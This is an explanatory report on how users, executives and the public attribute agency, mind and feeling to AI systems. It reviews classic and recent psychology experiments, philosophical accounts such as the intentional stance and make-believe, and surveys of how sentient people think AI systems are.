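# How users, executives and the public attribute agency to AI systems

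## What does it mean to treat an AI system as an agent?

People treat an AI system as an agent when they speak of it, or deal with it, as something that plans, decides and acts, rather than as a tool. Psychologists study this habit as mind perception, which is judging how much of a mind something has, and as anthropomorphism, which is attributing human characteristics, especially mental ones, to things that are not human. Research on both draws on work about cardboard triangles and chess programs done decades before today's chatbots. It concerns what people attribute, not whether any AI system has a mind.

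Suppose an accountant uses a chatbot to help draft a report. Over lunch she tells a colleague that it is just a tool. That afternoon she finds that the draft cites a court ruling that does not exist, and she says the chatbot lied. When she notices that a table is missing, she says the chatbot "decided" it was unimportant.

She has not necessarily contradicted herself. We can be sure only that she described the system with verbs that fit agents. That doesn't show whether she believes it has a mind that knew the truth and meant to deceive her, or whether she would grant it standing, which means treating it as a party whose interests, claims or contributions count for their own sake. She might, for example, say "it lied" and then delete the program without any concern for it.

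Language makes it easy to start treating an AI system as an agent. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts the program as a speaker. They doubt that grammar alone causes anthropomorphism, though it may strengthen it. Product names add to the confusion. Companies sell "AI agents", software that carries out tasks on its own, and a customer can use the term without attributing any agency to the product.

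### Moving shapes and chess computers

Even simple moving shapes can prompt this kind of description. In a classic demonstration, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a film, about two and a half minutes long, of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They told the first group of 34 only to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the movements as the actions of living beings, nearly always people. The other woman used geometric terms but called the large triangle "he" near the end. Nineteen of the women told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a girl, the girl escapes with the weaker man, and the other breaks up the house in a rage.

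A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive, mean, bullying or something similar. That much agreement suggests that their impressions of its character came more from how the shapes moved than from the viewers' imagination. When a third group watched the film backwards, all but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied far more.

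None of this shows that the women thought the cardboard had a mind, and Heider and Simmel did not ask them whether it did. The psychologists used the same vocabulary in their own list of scenes, where the triangles fight and one wins. They explained that a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow. The film is good evidence of how people describe things but almost no evidence of what they believe.

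In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a theory of why it is convenient to talk about machines as agents. Someone playing against a chess computer, he writes, could predict its next move in three ways. She could work through the program, assuming that the machine runs as designed (the design stance). She could trace the physical state of the circuits (the physical stance), which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. Or she could expect the most rational move, given the goal of checkmate, the rules and the information the machine has (the intentional stance). This last kind of prediction can fail if the machine malfunctions or if its design isn't good enough to find the best move. Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict in any other way.

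A person can take the intentional stance toward a machine without believing it has a real mind. A chess player predicts the same moves whether she says the computer has beliefs, information or, in Dennett's phrase, "Intentional whatnots". She does not need to decide whether it is conscious or a moral agent. The choice is practical, and she can refuse the stance if she accepts losing to the computer.

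The accountant's "it decided the table was unimportant" fits this account well, because it implies a prediction that the chatbot will drop tables unless she tells it to keep them. "It lied" fits less well, because she is blaming the chatbot rather than predicting what it will do. To find out what is behind such remarks, researchers have to ask people what they think a thing can do.

### Agency and experience

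The most influential attempt is *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Respondents compared 13 characters on a website: a fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, the respondent, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, and asked which character in each of the 78 possible pairs had more of it. About 2,000 people completed 2,399 surveys.

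The researchers found two clusters of capacities that rose and fell together across the characters. The first, which they named experience, covers the capacity to feel, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and joy. The second, which they named agency, covers self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Respondents rated God high on agency and low on experience, the infant low on agency and high on experience, and adults high on both.

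Respondents rated the robot Kismet as closer to God than to the infant. Theriault and Young (2014) summarise the result as showing that people may see a robot as capable of complex goals but less capable of pain or fear. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, add that adult humans also outrank robots on agency, but that the gap in experience is more striking. However, the description respondents read presented Kismet as more than a bare machine, calling it a "sociable" robot that picks up social signals and delivers "his own" in return (*Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, 2007).

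Six further surveys asked for personal judgments about the characters, and the two dimensions correlated with different judgments, which matters for discussions of AI and blame. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated far more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22), while how painful it would be to harm the character correlated far more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). Gray and colleagues tied this to an old distinction between moral agency and moral patiency. In the sense that psychologists study, someone has moral agency if others see them as able to do right or wrong, and so as open to praise and blame, and moral patiency if others see them as able to be wronged or benefited. In the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), Kurt Gray illustrated moral patiency with the man in a vegetative state,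 saying that anyone who thinks he still has feelings will find it wrong to withdraw life support.

These correlations are based on 13 characters, only one of which is a machine. A pattern found across characters as different as a frog, an infant and God may not hold across different chatbots. At least one judgment, the wish to save a character from destruction, correlated with both dimensions rather than just one.

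Standing is broader than moral patiency. Believing that something can suffer is one reason to grant it standing, but standing can also come from legal or social recognition. A company can own property and sue, though nobody supposes that it feels pain. Agency alone guarantees neither standing nor moral patiency. Freire and colleagues warn that crediting an AI system with competence or agency is not the same as crediting it with feelings or a welfare of its own.

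Experiments mostly support them. Gray and Wegner gave 45 people a description of a supercomputer. Some read that it could plan ahead and act independently with self-control, others that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions, and the rest that it was like an ordinary computer but more powerful. Those who read that it could plan rated its capacity to feel at 1.03 on a five-point scale, the same as those who read about the ordinary computer. They were also hardly more uneasy about it, whereas the computer that could feel made people very uneasy.

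Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, found a less clean separation with a much larger sample. In four experiments with 2,702 people, they described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as autonomous made people see it as more sentient, but describing it as sentient raised perceived autonomy more. Sentience also increased moral consideration more than autonomy did, while autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening. Moral consideration here means people's willingness to count AI systems among those owed fair treatment and care. Whether admiring an AI's competence makes people more willing to grant it moral standing is a separate dispute. The theory of moral typecasting, which holds that people sort others into doers and sufferers, plays a large part in it.

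### How many dimensions are there?

Psychologists disagree about whether people perceive minds along two dimensions. In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) had students each rate at least 40 things, from rocks and chairs to Siri and adult humans. They found a single scale, running from no mind to a highly developed one, that accounted for 80 to 85 percent of the variation. One dimension also dominated in the 2007 study, where experience explained 88 percent of the variation and agency only 8. Tzelios and colleagues used just 11 capacities across their four studies, and acknowledge that a longer list might change the result.

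Longer lists of mental capacities tend to produce more dimensions. *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) asked about 40 capacities and found three groups: body (hunger, pain), heart (pride, guilt, telling right from wrong) and mind (remembering, seeing, working toward a goal). *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (Malle, 2019) also found three, though not quite the same ones, which split into five under some conditions. Culture also seems to matter. *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* (Willard and McNamara, 2019) found agency and experience in American and Canadian samples, but in Fiji it found a third factor related to social relationships.

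Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Weisman and colleagues recovered the two original dimensions when they repeated the original procedure. They argue that comparing characters on one capacity at a time shows how people tell beings apart, while rating one character on many capacities shows how people think mental capacities are related. If that is right, agency and experience are still useful for comparing a chatbot with a person or a dog, which is mostly what AI researchers want them for.

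The 2007 version of agency groups memory and communication with morality, while both three-part models separate morality from the other two. This matters for AI because someone could easily think that a chatbot remembers and communicates very well but has no idea of right and wrong, and a single agency score would hide that difference.

### When people see a mind

The dimensions describe what people attribute, but they don't explain why the same person sees a mind in her laptop one day and not the next. The standard explanation for this change is the three-factor theory in *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007).

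Its first factor is knowledge. People know a great deal about humans, especially themselves, and they draw on that knowledge when something unfamiliar reminds them enough of a person. A chatbot does so through its language. Freire and colleagues observe that fluent, fitting prose has always come from people, and that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to dispel the impression of a person.

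The next factor is the wish to predict and control, which psychologists call effectance motivation. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010), students whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to say that the machine appeared to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students). Faulty computers differ from good ones in other ways too, so another study in the paper asked 32 people to rate 30 gadgets and varied only whether each was described as predictable. One was an alarm clock that either ran away or jumped on its owner when they pressed snooze. Participants rated the unpredictable gadgets higher on having a mind, intentions and emotions (2.02 against 1.69 on a seven-point scale).

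Both averages are close to the bottom of the scale, and the instructions had told people to answer literally. Most of them evidently did not think that an alarm clock had a mind, but unpredictability made them slightly less firm in denying it. They also found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so seeing more mind in a device did not mean thinking better of it. Dennett's account holds that the intentional stance is useful when a machine performs well, but it leaves out that people also attribute minds to machines that fail, as the accountant did in saying "it lied".

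The last factor is the wish for company. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo expected people who lack connection to other humans to find it in humanlike things. Waytz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chronically lonely people attributed more humanlike qualities to pets and gadgets.

### Users, executives and the public

If attribution depends on what people know, what they need to predict and what company they have, we shouldn't expect groups that relate to AI differently to agree. Dennett made a similar point in 1971. He wrote that the same person can, without inconsistency, take the intentional stance as a computer's opponent, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

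Users deal with a system directly, often every day, and have to anticipate what it will do next. Some also come to it for company, so all three factors apply to them. Many members of the public know AI mainly through news and fiction. They have less need to predict what any particular system will do and more reason to care about jobs, safety and regulation. Executives choose the systems, are responsible for the results and often have a product or a strategy to sell. An executive who calls software a coworker may believe it, may find it a convenient way to describe a workflow, or may be trying to appeal to investors. That statement is weaker evidence of belief than a user's answers to an anonymous survey.

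These expectations come from theory. The groups overlap, since an executive is usually also a user, and none of them is uniform. In the 2007 study, Republicans saw less agency in the robot than Democrats did, but this was one of 23 significant differences among 234 comparisons, and about a dozen would be expected by chance at the conventional threshold.

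## Why do people act socially toward machines they call tools?

In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations and, in its best-known script, imitated a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords from what the user typed and used them to form a question or prompt, so someone who mentioned her mother might be asked to say more about her family. Weizenbaum wrote that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. His secretary's reaction, which he described in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, is harder to explain. She had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

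People who would say, if asked, that a machine is only a machine often treat it as though someone were there. The secretary's story illustrates this pattern, which researchers have argued about ever since. It doesn't show, as Weizenbaum concluded, that even brief contact with a simple program could produce delusional thinking in normal people. A person can shut the door to write in her diary without believing that the diary is listening, and the secretary may just not have wanted her boss to read what she typed.

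People who act socially toward a machine they call a tool may be acting out of habit, without considering what the machine is. They may believe, at least partly, that it has a mind. Or they may be playing along, as an audience does with a puppet. An office worker who types "please" to a chatbot could have any of these reasons, and we can't tell which from the word alone.

### The politeness experiment

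The best-known evidence comes from a series of experiments that Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford ran in the 1990s under the heading "computers are social actors". They took a finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer and checked whether the finding still held. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) give the example of an author who phones to ask how you liked his book. You would probably be kinder to him than to somebody else who asked. In 1994 the group tested whether people would be just as tactful with a computer.

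Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the procedure, which she later repeated. A computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and the student rated how much she already knew about each. To make her feel that she was interacting with the machine, the experimenter had told her that it would pick facts to suit her from a stock of 1,000, but every student saw the same 20. She then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The computer told every student that she had got the same eight answers right, and it praised its own performance as a tutor as it went through the questions.

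Finally, each student rated the tutoring and scoring on 21 items, including "competent", "friendly" and "fair". Some students did this on the computer they had been using, some on an identical one in another room, and some on paper. Those who stayed at the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who moved to the one in the other room. Their answers also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies.

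The program gave students little reason to think of it as a person. It had no face or voice, called itself "this computer" rather than "I", and never mentioned feelings. The students were also experienced computer users, and people in these experiments denied being polite to a machine.

Each group had only ten students, and the walk to another room added a short break that might have lowered the ratings by itself. But the theory never depended on politeness alone, and *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) lists other studies from the same period. People rated a computer more favourably when the experimenters called it their teammate. They also thought a machine with a female voice knew more about love and relationships, and one with a male voice knew more about computers.

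Reeves and Nass concluded from the denials that interviews and surveys could not test their theory, because people are unaware of what they are doing. That may well be right, but if a denial never counts against the theory, all the evidence has to come from behaviour, so it matters a good deal whether other researchers can reproduce that behaviour.

### Why did the effect disappear?

Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, leaving out the paper version. Participants who stayed at the same computer gave an average rating of 5.7, as did those who moved to the other one. The answers varied about equally in both groups, so the supposed sign of white lies did not appear either.

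She thinks the original effect came from novelty. Students in the early 1990s used computers mostly for email and word processing, so a machine that responded to them socially was new. She cites research in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching but lost the advantage after three weeks. In another study, people who chatted for three weeks with a chatbot meant to be a friend rated it as less intimate and less likeable with each conversation.

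Heyselaar also argues that earlier studies found social responses to new technology, such as a talking navigation system in 2005, but not to familiar technology, such as robots in 2021. This argument is less convincing because few people had much experience with robots in 2021, and it is easy to label a device new or familiar once the result is known.

Gambino and colleagues had already proposed a different explanation, that people learn separate habits for each kind of device. In the 1990s users could model a conversation with a machine only on conversations with people, but today's users have years of practice with machines. A user who gives a voice assistant a curt command may be following a routine as automatic as thanking a waiter, but one she learned from using voice assistants. Social treatment should fade as people get used to a device if novelty explains it, whereas learning new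 habits should change people's behaviour without necessarily making it less social or more thoughtful.

Heyselaar acknowledges another possibility, that her participants were polite on both computers. People now assume that computers are connected, so the participants may have thought that the first computer would have access to what they entered on the second. Her numbers fit this rather well, since the 5.7 from the participants who changed computers is close to the 5.6 from the polite students in 1994 and well above the 4.5 from the blunt ones. However, comparing Stanford students with Dutch ones almost 30 years later is risky, and the Dutch students may simply have liked the program more. The replication is good evidence that the original result no longer holds for desktop computers, but much weaker evidence that people have stopped being polite to machines.

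The effect may still apply to chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that it does, partly because chatbots are new and partly because they give stronger social cues than desktop computers did. Novelty is becoming a poor explanation now that so many people use chatbots every day. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, cite research in which people with AI companions report sustained and meaningful emotional connections.

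### Habit

According to Reeves and Nass, anything that acted socially was a person for nearly all of human history, so our "old brains" never developed an automatic way to tell people from things that only act like them. Nass and Moon, in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), explain the behaviour as mindless: a cue such as a question or a compliment sets off a familiar social routine, and the person follows it without considering whether it makes sense with a computer. Nass and Moon reject anthropomorphism as an explanation. Reeves and Nass also call anthropomorphism rare, but they mean the mistaken belief that an object is human, a much narrower definition than most psychologists now use.

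This account explains the denials better than its rivals do, because people can follow a habit without noticing it. It also predicts that people will be more social toward a machine when they are tired or distracted, since Reeves and Nass say that treating it as a mere tool takes effort. Banks and Li cite evidence that people with a lot else to think about are especially inclined to see mental capacities in machines.

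However, the cues don't fully explain this behavior, because it also depends on what people believe they are talking to. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had people hold a typed conversation with a computer and told some of them that their partner was a person. Those who believed this did more to build a relationship.

Metzgar's *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI* describes a similar experiment with spoken conversation. Twenty-three people each had 40 conversations in a brain scanner with partners labelled as human or AI, though all the partners were the same AI system. Participants talked more to the "humans" and felt more connected to them, but were no more polite to them. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in politeness. Still, the results suggest that good manners may be mostly routine, while people's feeling of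 connection depends more on whether they think they are talking to a human.

*One size fits all?* used a robot version of a psychological test that measures whether people are mindful of others in small ways. Participants were less considerate toward the robots than people are toward humans, even after the researchers adjusted the task to suit robots. Findings like this are strong evidence against the slogan that media equal real life, but they don't rule out the more modest claim that people apply some social rules to machines without thinking.

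### Belief

Some people may act socially toward a machine because they think it has a mind, even if they tell researchers otherwise. If so, their behaviour should change when their belief does, and their concern should continue after the conversation ends. Someone who really thinks a chatbot gets lonely has reason to worry about it while she is at work.

Banks and Li tested whether companionship with a machine comes from habit alone. They recruited 46 people at places such as community fairs and a museum, and had each chat for 15 minutes with Jackie, a companion they had created on the Replika app. Half first read that Jackie "computes" and simulates warmth with no mind or emotion behind it. The other half read that Jackie "thinks" and is warm because of a deep mind and emotion. They reasoned that the description should make no difference if companionship comes from habit alone.

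People who had read about Jackie's mind were less sceptical that they could feel close to it and in tune with it, but they were no more likely to think it could inspire them or improve their lives. Ratings were generally low in both groups. When participants described Jackie in their own words, the two groups did not detectably differ in how much mind they described. It is therefore unclear whether reading about Jackie's mind changed anyone's beliefs, and the result only weakly supports the belief account.

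Surveys don't show which of the three accounts is right either, because their wording often fits all of them. In *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025), 40 percent of 500 American language model users said the model they use most acts as if it understands them at least some of the time. A person can say this without thinking the model understands anything, just as she can say an actor looks sad without thinking he is.

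The MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle has long argued that belief of this kind can be partial. In *Alone Together* (2011) she described children who had grown up with robot toys such as the Furby, a furry creature that seemed to learn English. They cared less about whether a toy was alive than about whether it was "alive enough" for some purpose, such as being a companion. She thought adults were coming to settle for the same thing. A child who talks this way has thought about the toy and decided that it is good enough for the purpose, which is more than a habit but isn't a claim about biology.

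Turkle has since become more worried. TechCentral.ie's *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, an October 2026 report from the news agency AFP, quotes her as saying that people who form a connection with a robot "start to think that it's alive" and that it loves them. It also refers to interviews with parents whose children are convinced that a person is inside the phone or computer. Such interviews can show that some children sincerely believe this, but not how many do.

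### Make-believe

The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer argue that people see a social robot as a depiction of a social agent, much as they see a ventriloquist's dummy. People who talk to a robot receptionist keep track of the plastic and motors, the robot as a depiction, and the character it depicts. They can therefore greet the receptionist and then tell the staff its battery is flat without feeling they have contradicted themselves.

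A story from Reeves and Nass shows how playing along differs from habit. The entertainer Shari Lewis once brought her hand puppet, Lamb Chop, to a congressional hearing on television violence and had it make a statement. A senator then asked, "Miss Lewis, do you agree with Lamb Chop?" He put the question to Lewis, so he seems to have known exactly who was talking and to have been playing along, though Reeves and Nass take this as a case of an old brain being fooled.

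Philosophers have extended the idea to chatbots. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but has meaning within a game of make-believe, and that people can still learn about the real world from it. In *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, Krueger and Roberts (2024) add that users pretend the character has a life of its own, which raises the question of what they imagine it doing when they aren't interacting with it.

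Tom Roberts, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, develops this account in *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds* (2026). According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, people who talk to an AI often imagine that it has thoughts and experiences, as they do with characters in a novel. Unlike a novel's reader, the user helps create the character, takes part in the story and hears about the real world from the character.

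Roberts thinks make-believe explains why people can be fond of a chatbot yet have few qualms about erasing its memory. Users enjoy the company, he says in the University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, but know that "little is at stake, morally speaking". This is the clearest difference between make-believe and belief, since both allow for real affection, but people who are pretending should stop being concerned for the chatbot when they stop pretending. A user might enjoy hearing that her chatbot missed her but never think of leaving it running for its sake.

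However, Roberts makes a philosophical argument and does not measure how people feel when they reset a chatbot. Neuroscience News goes further than he does by referring to "zero moral guilt", but some people are reluctant to switch robots off.

The politeness experiment is also hard to explain as make-believe. Nobody asked the students to pretend, the program had almost no personality, and people who are pretending can usually say so. Make-believe better explains how people treat a companion with a name and a personality than how they treat "this computer".

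Pretending does not make users safe either. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI (2025)* finds some insight in the account but argues that it does not resolve worries about emotional dependency, exploitation and delusion. Roberts himself warns that a likeable fictional character can persuade people of falsehoods because it also talks about the news. Novels rarely cause this problem because few readers rely on their characters for practical guidance, such as legal advice.

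### When behaviour and stated belief come apart

Psychologists have tried to get around the limits of self-report by measuring mind perception indirectly. One method adapts the Sally-Anne test, which was designed for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Someone who expects Sally to look in the basket is keeping track of what Sally believes, not just of where the marble is. Researchers can put a robot in Sally's place, see whether people make the same prediction, and then ask them directly whether the robot has a mind.

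Indirect signs that people see a mind in a machine often don't match what they say about it. Banks and Li summarise work by Koban and Banks (2024) in which most indirect signs of seeing a mind in a robot were unrelated to saying that it had one. They also cite Złotowski and colleagues (2018), who linked social treatment of machines to automatic humanising but not to humanising that people acknowledge. Banks and Li suggest that people may see a mind in a machine while dealing with it and sincerely deny it afterwards.

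This is close to what Nass and Reeves claimed in the 1990s, and it makes simple belief look less likely as a general explanation. But it doesn't show that people secretly believe robots have minds. A person watching a puppet show also expects the puppet to look for a marble where the puppet last saw it, as does anyone who takes Dennett's intentional stance toward the puppet.

Testing people while they do a second task might be a better way to separate habit from make-believe. If social behaviour is a habit, the distraction should leave it intact or even strengthen it. Pretending presumably takes imagination, so distraction should make people worse at it. Neither account has to cover everyone, and the same user could thank a chatbot by reflex and later enjoy it as a character.

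In one exception to the mismatch, Koban and Banks found that people who showed indirect signs of sensing feelings in a robot were also more likely to say it had a mind. If that holds for chatbots, a survey that asks whether an AI has a mind may mostly measure whether people sense feelings in it, and miss how readily they expect it to plan and act.

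## How much agency and feeling does the public say AI systems have?

Published estimates of how many people see sentience or consciousness in AI range from about one in ten to about three in four. Most of this range comes from differences in how researchers ask the question and what they count as a yes. Once we allow for these differences, the survey results are fairly consistent. Most people say that current AI systems feel little or nothing, a large minority aren't sure, and on average people rate the systems' ability to think much higher than their ability to feel.

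### Yes, no and not sure

The main series of surveys on the subject is Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, began it in 2021 with samples that match the adult population. Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) report on the first waves, one in 2021 and two in 2023, which had 3,500 respondents in total. The researchers defined sentience as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, and asked whether any existing robots or AIs are sentient. In 2023, 18.8 percent said yes, 42.2 percent said no and 39.0 percent were not sure.

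When the researchers asked again in November and December 2024, 17 percent of 1,099 people said sentient AI exists, 45 percent said it doesn't and 38 percent were not sure (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Only 25 percent said sentient AI is impossible. Because so many people are unsure, the same answers can support very different headlines. For the 2023 survey, both "One in five Americans think sentient AI exists" and "Fewer than half of Americans deny that sentient AI exists" are roughly true.

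"Robots and AIs" also covers many kinds of system, and people who picture different kinds are in effect answering different questions. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) cites AIMS data in which only 10 percent of people said that ChatGPT was sentient, so some of those who said yes to the general question were presumably thinking of something else. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports on a February 2026 survey that asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. In that survey, 29 percent mentioned chatbots and 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*.

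### Where does "two thirds" come from?

In 2024 the psychologist Clara Colombatto and her colleague Steve Fleming published a survey of 300 US residents that seemed to show something quite different. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, announced that two thirds of people surveyed think tools like ChatGPT have "some degree of consciousness". It quoted her as saying that for most of the general public, AI consciousness "is already a reality". Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* went further and told readers that most people believe these models have conscious experiences just as humans do. (The respondents were US residents in general, whether or not they used ChatGPT.)

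Participants rated ChatGPT on a scale from 1 to 100. A third chose 1, the lowest rating, and the "two thirds" figure includes everyone else, whether they chose 2 or 100.

A later experiment shows that a majority can choose a number above 1 even when most ratings are low. For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults in July and August 2024 to rate ChatGPT on the same scale, from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). A majority again chose a number above 1, this time 57 percent. But the average rating was 21.5 and the median was 6, so at least half of the participants rated ChatGPT at 6 or below.

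The same opinions can produce both kinds of result. Suppose ten people rate ChatGPT's consciousness at 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 45 and 85. Six of them chose a number above the minimum of 1, so a researcher can truthfully report that 60 percent attribute some consciousness to ChatGPT. Another researcher asks the same people whether ChatGPT is conscious, with the options yes, no and not sure. The person at 85 says yes, the people at 20 and 45 say they aren't sure, and the other seven say no. This researcher reports that 10 percent think ChatGPT is conscious. These ratings are invented, but their average (17.4) and median (5) are not far from the real ones.

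Both methods are reasonable. A yes/no question misses people who think consciousness unlikely but won't rule it out. A graded scale identifies them, but its low ratings are hard to interpret. Someone who answers 5 might think that ChatGPT has a very faint kind of experience, or that there is a one in twenty chance it has the full human kind, or might just dislike absolute answers. Even published accounts of the 2024 survey interpret the scale differently. The university wrote about degrees of consciousness, while Live Science said the scale measured how confident people were.

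*Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* used a 1–100 scale with 1,736 people in Poland, and 74 percent attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. This is good evidence that the American result did not arise by chance, but it has the same weakness, because "at least minimal" includes people who may have been almost certain that ChatGPT is not conscious.

Surveys can avoid this ambiguity by asking for a probability. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked a representative sample of 825 US adults, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and can feel pleasure or pain. The median answer was 5 percent among the public and 1 percent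 among the researchers. The averages were higher, at 16 and 12 percent, because a minority in each group gave high probabilities.

So the public and AI researchers were closer than the "two thirds" headlines would suggest. Both groups also expected the probability of AI with subjective experience to rise, with the public's median going from 30 percent for 2034 to 60 percent for 2100, and the researchers' from 25 to 70 percent. They differed more on which abilities require subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, but there was no ability for which most researchers thought it necessary. Someone who shares the public's view and then reads a good novel by a chatbot will have to give up that view or credit the chatbot with some experience, and we don't yet know which people tend to do.

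The forecasts for 2100 may overstate how open the public is to the idea of AI consciousness. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports experiments in which 3,455 people imagined dealing with advanced AI systems of the future. On average, they thought even the most advanced one was about as conscious as an ant, though they disagreed widely. It is easier to accept that some machine will be conscious by the end of the century than to say that a particular machine described to you is conscious.

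Survey answers, like everyday remarks about chatbots, may not reflect what people believe. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) criticizes the surveys by Colombatto and Fleming and by Dreksler and colleagues for treating answers as sincere beliefs. The objection is fair, but it also applies to answers that deny AI consciousness. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may well tick "no" because it seems the sensible answer.

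### Smarter than an infant, less purposeful than an ant

Sentience and consciousness are mainly about experience. Fewer surveys measure agency, and two recent ones appear to contradict each other.

Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, asked 529 people about mental capacities that fell into two groups, which he called Thinking and Experience. They rated ChatGPT below adults on Thinking, but above infants, animals and robots. On Experience, they rated it below everything except robots.

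Ladak and colleagues asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a plate to an adult human. Each participant saw 13 of the 26, each with a picture and a two-sentence description. Participants rated all 14 AI systems as having more agency than inanimate objects such as a rock or a hard drive, but less than an ant.

The questions help explain why ChatGPT outranked animals in one study but scored below an ant in the other. Ladak and colleagues measured agency by asking people to rate, from 0 to 100, the extent to which an entity can "make plans and work towards goals" and "exercise self-control". Neither question is about knowledge, memory or language, the abilities ChatGPT most obviously displays.

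The abstract of Stone's conference poster does not list the capacities that make up Thinking, but two other surveys show how much the choice of capacities affects the score. Colombatto and colleagues asked about ten capacities related to intelligence, including knowing, memory, communication and reasoning, and ChatGPT averaged 59 out of 100. In the 2023 AIMS data reported by Pauketat and colleagues, language models averaged 57.7 for analytical thinking but 45.0 for self-control, so a researcher who asks about analysis will find more "agency" than one who asks about self-control, even among the same people.

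How much agency AI seems to have also depends on what it is compared with. People can easily see AI as better than an infant at reasoning, but the comparison with an ant is harder because ants plainly work toward goals. The descriptions in the Ladak study may have raised the ant's rating further, since participants read that ants work together to build nests, find food and defend their colony. They read that ChatGPT can hold conversations and answer questions, with no mention of any goal. The two AI systems rated highest on agency, Meta's Cicero and Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, play strategy games, and their descriptions mentioned strategy.

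Participants gave ants more agency than chickens, so an AI system could rank below an ant and still be about level with a chicken or a human toddler, as Cicero was (39 out of 100). Jennie, a robot puppy, had the lowest rating of the AI systems, at 22.

The two results are compatible. People seem to think that ChatGPT knows and reasons much better than an infant, but doubt that it has its own purposes or can restrain itself. If agency means planning, deciding, self-control and action, the questions in the Ladak study are closer to measuring it, while Stone's Thinking is closer to what we usually call intelligence.

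The studies agree that people attribute relatively little feeling to AI systems. When Ladak and colleagues asked about physical or emotional pain and pleasure, participants rated ChatGPT no higher than a rock. Jennie the puppy scored highest among the AI systems, at 17 out of 100, but still far below an ant. Colombatto and colleagues found an average of 12 for ten emotional states such as fear, guilt and happiness. AIMS respondents gave language models a higher average for feelings, 31.9, but they too rated feeling well below thinking.

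People's behaviour also suggests that they distinguish between intelligence and feeling in AI systems. In an experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, participants guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could then change their answer after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. Those who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who attributed more feeling to it took its advice slightly less often.

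Moral judgments don't exactly follow the ratings of mind. Ladak and colleagues also asked how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. On these two questions, which together measure moral agency, a Tesla Full Self-Driving car scored 55 out of 100, about the same as a chimpanzee, although Cicero scored higher than the car on planning and self-control. The wording may partly explain the car's score, since a person can think it would be terrible for a car to run somebody over without thinking that the car itself would have done wrong.

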